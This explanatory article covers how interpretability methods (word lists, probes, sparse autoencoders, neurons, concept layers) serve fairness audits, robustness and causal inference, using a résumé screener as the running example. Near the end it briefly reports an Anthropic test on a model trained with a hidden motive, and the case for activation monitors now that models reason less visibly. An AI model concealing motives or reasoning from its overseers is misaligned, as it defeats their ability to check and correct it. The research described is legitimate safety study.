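# Why interpretability matters for fairness, robustness and causal inference in language models

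## What a transparent feature is and the three uses claimed for it

Interpretability research tries to explain what a machine learning model does in terms a person can understand. Much of it now concerns language models, which take in text and compute an output, either text or a score, using a very large number of values that nobody set by hand. Part of this research looks for readable features, such as "mentions religion" or "written in the first person", in a model's input texts or in the intermediate numbers it computes. Researchers commonly justify the search by three uses: auditing a model for discrimination, checking that it will still perform well on new data, and drawing causal conclusions from text.

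An employer might use a language model to read each résumé and answer yes or no to offering an interview. The employer might want to know whether the model uses the applicant's race, whether it will still work on next year's applicants, and whether a phrase in the résumé, such as "led a team", causes the applicant to get an interview.

Discrimination by software that screens job applicants is already a practical concern. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2018 report that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which supplies screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) cite that ruling as background in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, an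 audit of fourteen language models. They built pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name, one distinctively Black and one distinctively White, and collected a yes or no from each model on 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, favoured the White names by 2.12 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of the Black names.

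The audit did not require looking inside any of the models. But it covers only names, and a model may also infer race from a proxy, such as a college name. A proxy is a permitted piece of information that reveals a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race or gender, that a decision should not depend on.

If the model alone decides, the question about the phrase is what the model's output depends on. If a recruiter reads the résumé, the question is how a text affects a person, and answering it requires different evidence.

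### Features, activations and directions

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as being able to explain something to people, or show it to them, in terms they understand. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) distinguishes interpretability methods from explanations. An interpretability method is any approach that extracts insights into a mechanism of a language system, and an explanation also communicates those insights to the people who need them. This definition is broad enough to include plain measurement. The paper notes that a regulator might only need to know that performance does not differ much between two groups of people.

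A feature is a measurable property of a text or of a model's internal state. The length of a résumé is a feature, and so is the 400th number in a list that the model computes while reading it. A feature is transparent when a person can state its meaning and check that meaning against examples. To check a feature described as "mentions volunteer work", two readers could mark which of fifty résumés mention it and see whether the feature is high on those. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define an interpretable feature in nearly the same way, as one whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept.

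Transparent features do not make a whole model transparent. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes a model that a person could work through from start to finish, a model whose parts each have an intuitive meaning, and a training procedure whose behaviour people understand. Readable features help with the meaning of the parts, but Lipton cautions that the weight a model puts on a readable feature can change depending on which other features the model includes. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

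Some features come straight from the words, and others come from activations. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each piece of text. This list is called an activation. On the usual account, which Peng and colleagues follow, a single number in the list tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a line in the space of activations along which one concept varies.

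A toy case with two numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the activation for a résumé is x = (2, 1) and the direction for "volunteer work" is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The résumé's score on the concept is the product v · x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Researchers then have a few standard operations:

- **Probing** finds the direction. The researcher labels a set of texts for the concept and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activation. The probe's weights give v.
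- **Ablation** takes the concept out. Subtracting the score times the direction, x − 2v, gives (0.8, −0.6), whose score on v is zero. The model then carries on from the altered activation, and the researcher sees whether its answer changes. Some researchers set the score to a neutral value, such as the average, rather than zero.
- **Steering** turns the concept up or down. Adding 3v gives (3.8, 3.4), whose score is 5.

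A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but not whether the model uses it. A model may represent an applicant's gender without using it to score the applicant. Ablation and steering test for use by changing the feature's value and checking whether the output changes. The best-known demonstration of steering, which Peng and colleagues recount, came from the AI company Anthropic. Its researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a few active units out of many. When they increased the activation along that direction, the chatbot worked the bridge into its responses.

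### The original claim, and a doubt about it

Doshi-Velez and Kim gave the standard argument for why interpretability helps with fairness, robustness and causality. People want machine learning systems to be fair and robust as well as accurate. They also want causality, by which Doshi-Velez and Kim mean that the change a model predicts from a perturbation will also occur in the real system. These criteria often cannot be fully quantified. Nobody can list every confound that might make a credit score discriminatory, or write every test that a partly self-driving car should pass. But if the system can explain its reasoning, a person can at least judge whether that reasoning is sound by these criteria.

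The argument rests on what they call incompleteness, which they distinguish from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it. Incompleteness is a gap in the problem statement, and it produces a bias of unknown size. For example, an employer who writes down protections for race and gender may have overlooked another bias, which an explanation might reveal.

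Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that the claim is conditional. They say a system does not need explaining if its errors do little harm or if people have studied its problem thoroughly in real use, and postal code sorting is one of their examples. They also concede that researchers in fairness and privacy had formalised their criteria, and that rigorous work had followed "without the need for interpretability". If the résumé screener's employer only requires that men and women receive interviews at the same rate, anyone can test this by comparing the two rates. The case for looking inside the model therefore has to rest on problems that this comparison misses.

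They made their argument without running an experiment, and they set out how others should test it. The most direct test gives real users a real task and measures whether the explanation helps them identify errors, discover new facts or reduce discrimination. Simpler tasks with lay people, and formal stand-ins such as the number of features in a model, are cheaper but need some link back to real tasks.

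A year earlier, Lipton had collected much the same motives from the literature: trust, causality, transfer to new settings, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. He found that they all arise when the formal objective, usually accuracy on test data, does not match what people care about in use. For example, a hiring algorithm should serve productivity, ethics and legality, but nobody can optimise the last two directly. Lipton doubted, however, that "interpretability" is a single property that serves all these ends, and some of them may not require it. If trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, proven accuracy is enough to justify it without an interpretation.

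One of Lipton's cases, taken from work by Caruana and colleagues, shows how the motives for interpretability overlap. A model that predicted death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model for triage would have given those patients less care, and the prediction would have failed. Because the feature "has asthma" is readable, a doctor who knows how hospitals treat asthma can spot both the causal error and the coming failure in deployment, using knowledge the model lacked.

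Lipton also warned against after-the-fact explanations. Journalists and social scientists had shown that crediting admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A model tuned to give pleasing explanations could do the same. Lipton recommended that anyone who claims interpretability define the term, state the objective, and show evidence that the interpretation achieves it.

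### Fairness as a comparison of rates

Demographic parity requires that a decision be independent of the protected attribute. For two groups, A and B, it means

Pr(interview | A) = Pr(interview | B).

In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has a weaker test, the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) notes that demographic parity is the stricter of the two.

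Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call equal error rates equalized odds. This criterion requires both groups to have the same chance of an interview among applicants who would do the job well, and likewise among applicants who would not. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only among applicants who would do the job well.

The invented figures below describe two screeners assessing the same 200 applicants. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each, with 60 qualified in A and 40 in B.

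| Screener | Group | Qualified, interviewed | Unqualified, interviewed | All interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 48 of 60 (80%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 56% |
| X | B | 32 of 40 (80%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 44% |
| Y | A | 45 of 60 (75%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 50% |
| Y | B | 35 of 40 (87.5%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 50% |

Each screener makes 40 mistakes. Screener X has equal error rates but fails demographic parity, because its ratio of 44 to 56 is about 0.79, just under four-fifths. Screener Y has demographic parity but unequal error rates. When the groups differ in their share of qualified people, only a useless screener can meet both criteria. If t is the interview rate among the qualified and f is the rate among the unqualified, and both are the same across groups, then group A's overall rate is 0.6t + 0.4f and group B's is 0.4t + 0.6f. These are equal only when t = f, which means the screener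 picks qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a lottery would.

Hardt and colleagues prefer equal error rates for a related reason. A perfect screener would interview 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, which would violate demographic parity. An employer could satisfy demographic parity by picking carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as the totals matched. Hardt and colleagues also reject hiding the protected attribute from the model, because other features often encode it.

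Checking either criterion requires only the decisions, the true outcomes and group membership. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" and prove that quite different patterns of dependence, which people might judge differently, can produce identical statistics. Two screeners could both produce the rows for X, one by reading job history and the other by reading college names that serve as a proxy for race. Distinguishing them requires some view of the features, along with what Hardt and colleagues describe as subjective interpretation or causal assumptions, which they wanted to avoid.

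### New data and causal effects

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from patient records at several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how often they see the condition and in how their staff write. The classifier learns to rely on formatting markers because they reveal the hospital, which helps predict the diagnosis. Its accuracy then drops at hospitals outside the training set. A feature like this, which is predictive in the training data but not elsewhere, is called a shortcut.

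The simplest test of robustness is to hold one hospital's records out of training and measure the model's accuracy on them. This works for any shift that existing data already samples. Nobody has data on next year's applicants, so the hope is that a person who can read the model's features will recognise that the formatting marker will not last.

Causal inference starts from potential outcomes. For one applicant, let Y(1) be the result (interview or no interview) if the résumé contains "led a team", and Y(0) the result if it does not. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all applicants. Each applicant sends only one résumé, so nobody observes both values for the same person.

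Comparing applicants who used the phrase with those who did not can be badly misleading about the phrase's effect. Suppose 100 applicants are experienced and 100 are not, and recruiters ignore the phrase and interview half of the experienced applicants and a tenth of the others. If 80 of the experienced and 20 of the inexperienced applicants used the phrase, the interview rate is 42% with it and 18% without it, even though it had no effect. Experience is a confounder here, a factor that influences both the treatment (using the phrase) and the outcome (getting an interview) and so distorts the comparison. Comparing applicants within each level of experience reduces the difference to zero.

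That repair requires the analyst to have measured every confounder, which no data can confirm. The treatment must also mean the same thing for everyone, and one applicant's treatment must not affect another's outcome. Finally, there must be overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant has some chance of using the phrase and some chance of not using it, since otherwise there is no one to compare. Assigning the phrase by coin flip ensures overlap and prevents confounding.

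Overlap is especially hard to satisfy with text. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) considers the effect of a polite or rude tone. The other content of a message may confound that effect, so an analyst might adjust for the whole text. But the text determines the tone, so messages with identical wording can't differ in tone. The analyst needs a reduced description of the text that keeps the confounders and drops the rest, and transparent features are one candidate.

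### Where the goals meet and where they conflict

Each of these goals requires finding out what an outcome depends on. A fairness audit tests whether the decision depends on race, a robustness check tests whether accuracy depends on the hospital or the year, and a causal study tests whether getting the interview depends on the phrase.

In some settings, one property serves both fairness and robustness. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, study cases where the label and the protected attribute together produce the input, as pneumonia and a patient's sex both affect a chest X-ray. They prove that if a model's scores have the same distribution across groups for each true label (a stricter form of equal error rates), its average loss stays the same when the link between label and group changes. For the screeners in the table, suppose next year's qualified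 applicants are 80 from group A and 20 from group B, and the unqualified are 20 and 80. Screener X still errs on 20% of applicants because its error rate doesn't depend on the group. Screener Y's error rate rises to 22.5%, and it loses demographic parity, interviewing 62.5% of group A and 37.5% of group B.

The result depends on the direction of causation. When the text causes the label, as when moderators judge a post, Feder and colleagues report that a model unaffected by some attribute of the text will satisfy a condition similar to demographic parity instead. A résumé screener could be either case, depending on its training label. If the label is "performed well in the job", the applicant's skill came first and shaped the résumé, whereas if it is "a recruiter invited this person", the résumé influenced the label.

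Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, turn this into a general account of why the goals conflict. They argue that each goal requires a model to stay the same under some change. Fairness requires this when a protected attribute changes, and robustness when the environment changes. Explainability requires the model to ignore irrelevant changes and respond predictably to relevant ones. A model can improve its accuracy on the training data by using any predictive correlation, so accuracy conflicts with all three goals. Conflicts arise when a requirement applies to every dependence, so they propose applying it only to chosen causal pathways.

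They illustrate this with simulated data on hospital readmission. Age affects readmission through laboratory results, which they count as legitimate, and also directly and through type of insurance, which they count as unfair. Hospitals differ in real policy and in meaningless recording habits. A method that penalised every dependence on age weakened the legitimate path along with the unfair ones, and it lost considerable accuracy without becoming more robust. A model built from the causal graph did best on fairness, privacy and explainability, but a method with partial causal knowledge, trained across several hospitals, did better at a hospital outside the training data.

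This is weak support for the general claim. Binkyte and colleagues chose a single artificial system because it shows the conflict clearly, and they gave the winning model the true graph. They accept that a wrong graph enforces the wrong invariances, and that some disputes over fairness are about values, which no graph can settle. The simulation also had named columns for insurance and laboratory results, whereas a résumé is unstructured text. Someone has to find and name its features before anyone can judge whether a pathway is fair, which is probably the best reason to want transparent features in this setting.

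### Studying a model and studying the world

Peng and colleagues divide the uses of sparse autoencoders into understanding language models and understanding the world. Feder and colleagues similarly divide their survey into estimating effects from text and making language systems more reliable. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) notes that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

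Findings about a model do not automatically apply to the world, or vice versa. If ablating "volunteer work" lowers the screener's score, the screener depends on that concept, but this does not show whether volunteer work makes someone a better employee or influences a human recruiter. Lipton allows that interpreting a model may still generate hypotheses for scientists to test by experiment. Peng and colleagues point out that once a concept has a name, researchers can label the texts for it directly, without using the activations.

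The evidence also differs between people and models. A researcher studying people sees only one outcome per reader and has to randomise or adjust. This fundamental problem of causal inference largely goes away with a model, because the researcher can run the screener on a résumé with and without the phrase and see both outcomes. Making the edit is still hard. Feder and colleagues ask how anyone would turn a book review into a restaurant review while leaving everything else the same.

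Paired résumés can be used to test both employers and language models. Gao and colleagues took their design from a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names. The gap of 3.01 points in favour of Black names comes from one language model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, under one prompt.

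## Choosing features for text: word counts, questions, probes and sparse autoencoders

An auditor of the résumé screener must first decide which features of a résumé to measure. The methods differ mainly in how much the analyst must know beforehand. Counting words requires knowing which words matter, but an analyst can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without naming any concept first. The methods also differ in what they describe, since word counts describe the text and activations describe what one particular model has computed from it. An employer who only wants to know what influences human recruiters doesn't need activations.

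### Word lists and topic models

To measure "mentions volunteer work" with a word list, the analyst writes down terms such as "volunteer", "charity" and "food bank", and a program totals their occurrences in each résumé. The method needs little computation and no access to any model, and anyone can check a score by looking at the words that produced it. Its mistakes are also easy to see. It gives zero to an applicant who "coached a girls' football team at weekends, unpaid" and one to a salaried accountant who "managed the charity's payroll".

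A topic model takes a collection of texts, finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, and estimates what share of each document belongs to each group. For example, a résumé might be 60% from a group whose most common words are "ledger", "audit" and "tax", and 40% from a group with "team", "staff" and "rota". The analyst sets the number of groups in advance and names the groups afterwards. A topic model requires less prior knowledge than a word list, but its groups may not match any concept the analyst cares about. Topic shares are more useful for finding résumés on similar subjects, which matters for the later discussion of confounding.

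### Questions for a language model

An analyst who can state a concept in a sentence can use a language model to look for it. The analyst gives the model each résumé with a question, such as "Does this résumé mention unpaid work for a charity or community group?", and records the yes-or-no answers in a column. The analyst no longer has to predict the wording, so the feature should now include the football coach and exclude the salaried accountant.

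Each question has to be answered for each text, so forty questions about 10,000 résumés require 400,000 answers. But any capable model can answer them, and the method doesn't require access to the screener's internals. The questions need to be written carefully. Lipton's warning about "leadership" applies here, because a model will answer a question about leadership whether or not the word has a settled meaning.

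The answers still describe only the text. If the answering model finds volunteer work in a résumé, the screener may have ignored it.

### Probes

To see whether the screener itself represents volunteer work, the analyst can train a probe on its activations. The labels may come from the yes/no answers above. The trained probe then scores each new résumé.

Reading activations takes little computation, but it requires either the model's weights or the help of whoever holds them, and an outside auditor of a commercial screener may have neither. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, add that every new concept needs its own probe, with no guarantee that the probes will be compatible. They also cite earlier work in which probes accurately read information from randomised embeddings. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons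 of AI Interpretability*, report that several methods, including probes and SAEs, can give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. A high probe score therefore has to be compared with the score on such a network before it counts as evidence about what the screener learned.

### Models with a concept layer

A developer training a new model can build the named concepts into it. Madsen and colleagues trace this idea to the concept bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues (2020). This model first computes a score for each concept, c = φ(x), then predicts from those scores alone, y = ψ(c). If ψ is linear, the prediction is a weighted sum of named concepts. Training requires labels for every concept as well as for the final answer. Because no fixed list covers everything in a text, later versions add an unnamed channel for the rest, with a penalty that discourages it from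 repeating information in the named concepts.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs applied this to Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. No concept list existed at the scale of modern training data, so they first extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into just over 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator to label any chunk of text with these concepts, and used it on more than a trillion tokens, the word pieces that language models read.

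They placed the concept layer just before the model's output. The score for each possible output token y then splits exactly into parts:

ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y).

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is a residual that belongs to no concept. Suppose a résumé screener built this way gives "yes" a score of 2.0, made up of 1.1 from management experience, 0.5 from volunteer work, −0.2 from gaps in employment, and a residual of 0.6. The analyst knows without rerunning the model that removing the volunteer work contribution must lower the score to 1.5. The residual also shows how much of the score the named concepts do not account for.

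Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens. When an analyst deletes a word to see what changes, an ordinary model's output may change because the gap is unfamiliar. This common testing problem is less of a problem for Steerling-8B because it was trained on text with gaps.

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable only if its arithmetic is exact, its concept descriptions are accurate, and the named concepts account for a stated share of the prediction. They give the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The contributions would still add up correctly, but the label would be incomplete. This would be a serious failure in a hiring audit, because auditors could miss a proxy for gender if its label seemed harmless.

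Steerling-8B was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion with more code and mathematics. Its average benchmark score came within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The concept layer took up 4% of the parameters. In smaller training runs spanning a thousandfold range of computing power, the loss in performance stayed small and did not grow, while the measures of interpretability improved.

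These results are evidence against the assumption that an interpretable model must be much weaker, at least up to eight billion parameters. However, Guide Labs chose the interpretability measures itself, and applying the results to models the size of today's leading ones would be an extrapolation. The method also suits developers better than auditors, because it works best when the concepts are present from the start of training. Madsen and colleagues say it can also apply to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, but with weaker guarantees.

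### How a sparse autoencoder works

All the activation methods so far need someone to name the concept first. An SAE needs only activations. It takes an activation x, a list of D numbers, and rewrites it as a list z of M latents, where M is usually larger than D and most of the latents are zero. In the common "top-k" version, which Peng and colleagues set out, the steps are:

- **Encoder:** a = W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc. Each row of the matrix W_enc is a direction, and a holds the activation's score on every direction, adjusted by the constants b_pre and b_enc.
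- **Sparsity rule:** z = ReLU(TopK(a)). TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative score to zero.
- **Decoder:** x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. The SAE rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction for each active latent, multiplied by that latent's value.
- **Loss:** L = ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make this small.

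An older version uses a penalty on the total size of the latents instead of a TopK step. The loss becomes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, and a larger λ pushes more latents to zero. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without pressure towards sparsity, the network could reproduce its input without separating anything. We can expect readable latents because a large collection of texts covers many concepts, but a single sentence contains only a few.

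We can reuse the toy activation from the previous section, x = (2, 1). Suppose the SAE has four latents, its constants are all zero, and the decoder uses the same directions as the encoder.

| Latent | Direction | Score | Value if k = 2 | Value if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |

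With k = 2, the decoder computes 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1), a perfect reconstruction. With k = 1, it returns (1.2, 1.6), and the loss is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

The penalty version has the same trade-off. Keeping both latents gives a loss of 3λ, and keeping only the first gives 1 + 2λ. If λ is 0.1, keeping both gives the lower loss, at 0.3 against 1.2. If λ is 1.5, dropping the second gives the lower loss, at 4 against 4.5, but the shorter description omits whatever latent 2 stood for.

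In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained an SAE on a model that sorts news articles into four subjects. Each activation had 768 numbers, and the SAE had 6,144 latents, eight of which could be active for any one token. One latent responded to sports statistics.

Training a sparse autoencoder does not label its latents. To describe a latent, researchers commonly show a language model some texts where the latent is high and some where it is low, and ask what the high ones have in common. They then use yes/no questions to test whether the description predicts the latent's values on other texts.

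With thousands of latents, the analyst also has to decide which to examine. Kerrigan and colleagues rank them by the classifier's mistakes. For example, a user can find the latents with the highest share of science and technology articles that the classifier labeled as business. For the résumé screener, an auditor with data on job performance could rank latents by how often the screener rejected people who would have done the job well. Five doctoral students who tried the tool on the news classifier found the rankings helpful, but some doubted the SAE itself, partly because certain latents had no clear meaning or did not activate on test sentences as their examples suggested.

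To use an SAE on the screener, an analyst has to collect the screener's activations on many texts, train the SAE and label its latents. An analyst interested only in the résumés can skip the first step by training the SAE on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes for whole documents. The latents then describe the résumés and give no information about the screener.

### Where sparse autoencoders lose to simpler methods

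SAEs did poorly in two large comparisons in 2025, both of which Peng and colleagues summarise. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. For each task they trained an ordinary probe on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and another classifier on the latents of an SAE for the same model. The SAE added no predictive power in tests with scarce data, noisy labels or unbalanced classes, although one might expect a short list of meaningful latents to help when labels are few or unreliable.

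Wu and colleagues built the other comparison, a benchmark called AxBench, using texts generated with and without each of 500 concepts. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the SAE, including a probe on activations from Gemma-2-2B and asking a language model directly. AxBench also tested steering, typically by having the model answer a question such as "where should I visit today?" while bringing in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model scored the response for fluency, relevance and presence of the concept. Raising the best-matching SAE latent did worse than fine-tuning the model on suitable examples or telling it to include the concept.

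Peng and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. An SAE rebuilds an activation from a shorter description, so its latents cannot contain more information than the activation did, and usually contain less. In the toy example with k = 1, no classifier trained on the latents could recover the score on latent 2. Steering does worse than prompting for a different reason: developers train language models to follow instructions, and "mention the bridge" is an easy one.

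Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had its own negative results on practical tasks, announced in 2025 that it would give SAE research a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, Smith and seven co-authors described the team's wider shift from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems where it could measure progress directly.

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they cover only one kind of task. In both comparisons, the researcher named the concept in advance and the method had to detect or produce it. Researchers cannot train a probe or write a question for a concept that nobody has thought of, but an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts. They cite successes in finding which concepts in news headlines predict engagement, and in tracing which concepts a model represents while it completes a poem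 or adds two numbers.

The distinction fits the evidence well, though Peng and colleagues propose it in a position paper without testing it in a new experiment. Movva, who shares first authorship, also led the headline study. On their view, SAEs have a narrower use than their early promise suggested. In a hiring audit, an SAE might reveal a latent for "career break to care for a relative" that nobody had thought to check. Once auditors have named the concept, a yes/no question or a probe will usually measure it better than the SAE does.

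### Reading single neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because the model's own neurons seemed uninterpretable. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes a single number, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the activation. It is therefore much like a latent that the model already has, so an analyst who could interpret neurons would not need to train an SAE.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that most neurons are interpretable. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had started a project at OpenAI that in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new paper used newer tools on the open model Qwen3-32B and counted each neuron's positive and negative values separately. It estimates that roughly 90% have one main function, about 7% have two related functions,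 and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing. One neuron, for example, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata sees one concept that grew by sensible steps, but a stricter reader might count two or three. The difference matters to an auditor because a neuron labelled "do it yourself" that also responds to other words containing "iy" would be a poor measure of practical skills.

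*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, tested the claim on another Qwen model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of neurons, a judge model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages where a neuron fired. This test is easy because even a vague description can separate a neuron's strongest examples from unrelated passages. In a harder test, a model simulated a neuron's strong activations from its description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

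The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post, measured 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to be kept for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number kept was still about twenty times higher in the largest model than in the smallest. So even if each neuron is readable, a complete account of one answer gets longer in larger models. This is less of a concern for an auditor looking for a single concept.

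At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the activation as well as what makes it fire. They read the additions with the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The questions seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automated description of what makes the neuron fire did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

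Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then compared neurons with other detectors of harmful text. Neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. As in the SAE comparisons, the detection result favours using labels for a known concept if the analyst has them. Neurons are attractive when there are no labels, because they need no training of their own.

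### Translating activations into sentences

Another line of work describes an activation in ordinary sentences instead of a list of latents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two models that start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other reconstructs the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. The method has the same structure as an SAE, with text in place of the latents.

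A good reconstruction does not guarantee a true explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note that training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, although they found that the explanations became more informative as it progressed. The explanations could reveal traits of a user that the context implied, such as gender or occupation. An auditor might learn that a screener had inferred an applicant's gender from a résumé with no name on it. As with a probe, the auditor would still have to test whether the screener used the inferred gender.

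Anthropic tested the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. An automated auditor using these explanations identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, without seeing the training data behind it. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded in fewer than 3%. Some explanations contained made-up details. One included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements, and try to confirm their findings with independent methods.

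The method also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. For 10,000 résumés of 500 tokens each, explaining every activation in one layer at 200 tokens per explanation would take a billion tokens. An auditor would have to pick a few activations from a few résumés.

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break a model into readable components and explain how they produce its behaviour. By December 2026 it had shifted its focus to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor can learn less from their outputs. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

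### Matching the feature to the situation

| Situation | Kind of feature | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| The concept has fixed wording, such as a college name | Word list | The texts |
| The analyst wants the broad subjects of a large collection | Topic model | The texts |
| The concept is easy to state but people word it in many ways | Yes/no question | The texts and any capable language model |
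| The question is whether a model represents a named concept | Probe | The model's activations and labelled texts |
| A developer wants a new model whose scores split into named concepts | Concept layer | Control of training and concept labels |
| Nobody has named the concepts a model may be using | SAE or single neurons | The model's activations |
| Nobody has named the concepts that matter in a set of texts | SAE on embeddings, then yes/no questions | The texts, an embedding model and a language model |
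| A few puzzling outputs need a lead to follow up | Translation of activations into text | The model's activations, a trained translator and an independent check |

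## Checking that a feature means what its label says

A latent's label is a language model's guess, and the model may have picked out the wrong pattern in the examples it read. Suppose the résumé screener has a latent labelled "unpaid work for a charity". Before relying on the label, an analyst can check whether it predicts the latent's activity on new text, whether the latent responds to every case of the concept, whether a second training run produces the latent again, and whether the screener uses it.

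### Testing the label on new text

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that several later studies adopted. One model reads 40 snippets in which a latent is active and writes a description of the latent. A second model, the judge, reads the description and new snippets, then predicts which ones activate the latent. The detection score measures how well the judge predicts this.

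*Semantic Regexes* (2025) computes detection as balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on excerpts that activate the latent and its accuracy on those that don't. Suppose the judge reads 20 résumé excerpts, 10 of which activate the "unpaid work" latent. If it picks out 9 of those 10 and wrongly picks 2 of the others, it is right on 90% of the active excerpts and 80% of the inactive ones, so the score is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5.

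Testing a label on equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts makes the label of a rare concept look more accurate than it is. A judge using the label might pick 90% of the excerpts where the latent is active and 20% of the others. If the latent is active in 100 of 10,000 excerpts, the judge would pick 90 of those 100 and 1,980 of the other 9,900, so only about 4% of its picks would be right.

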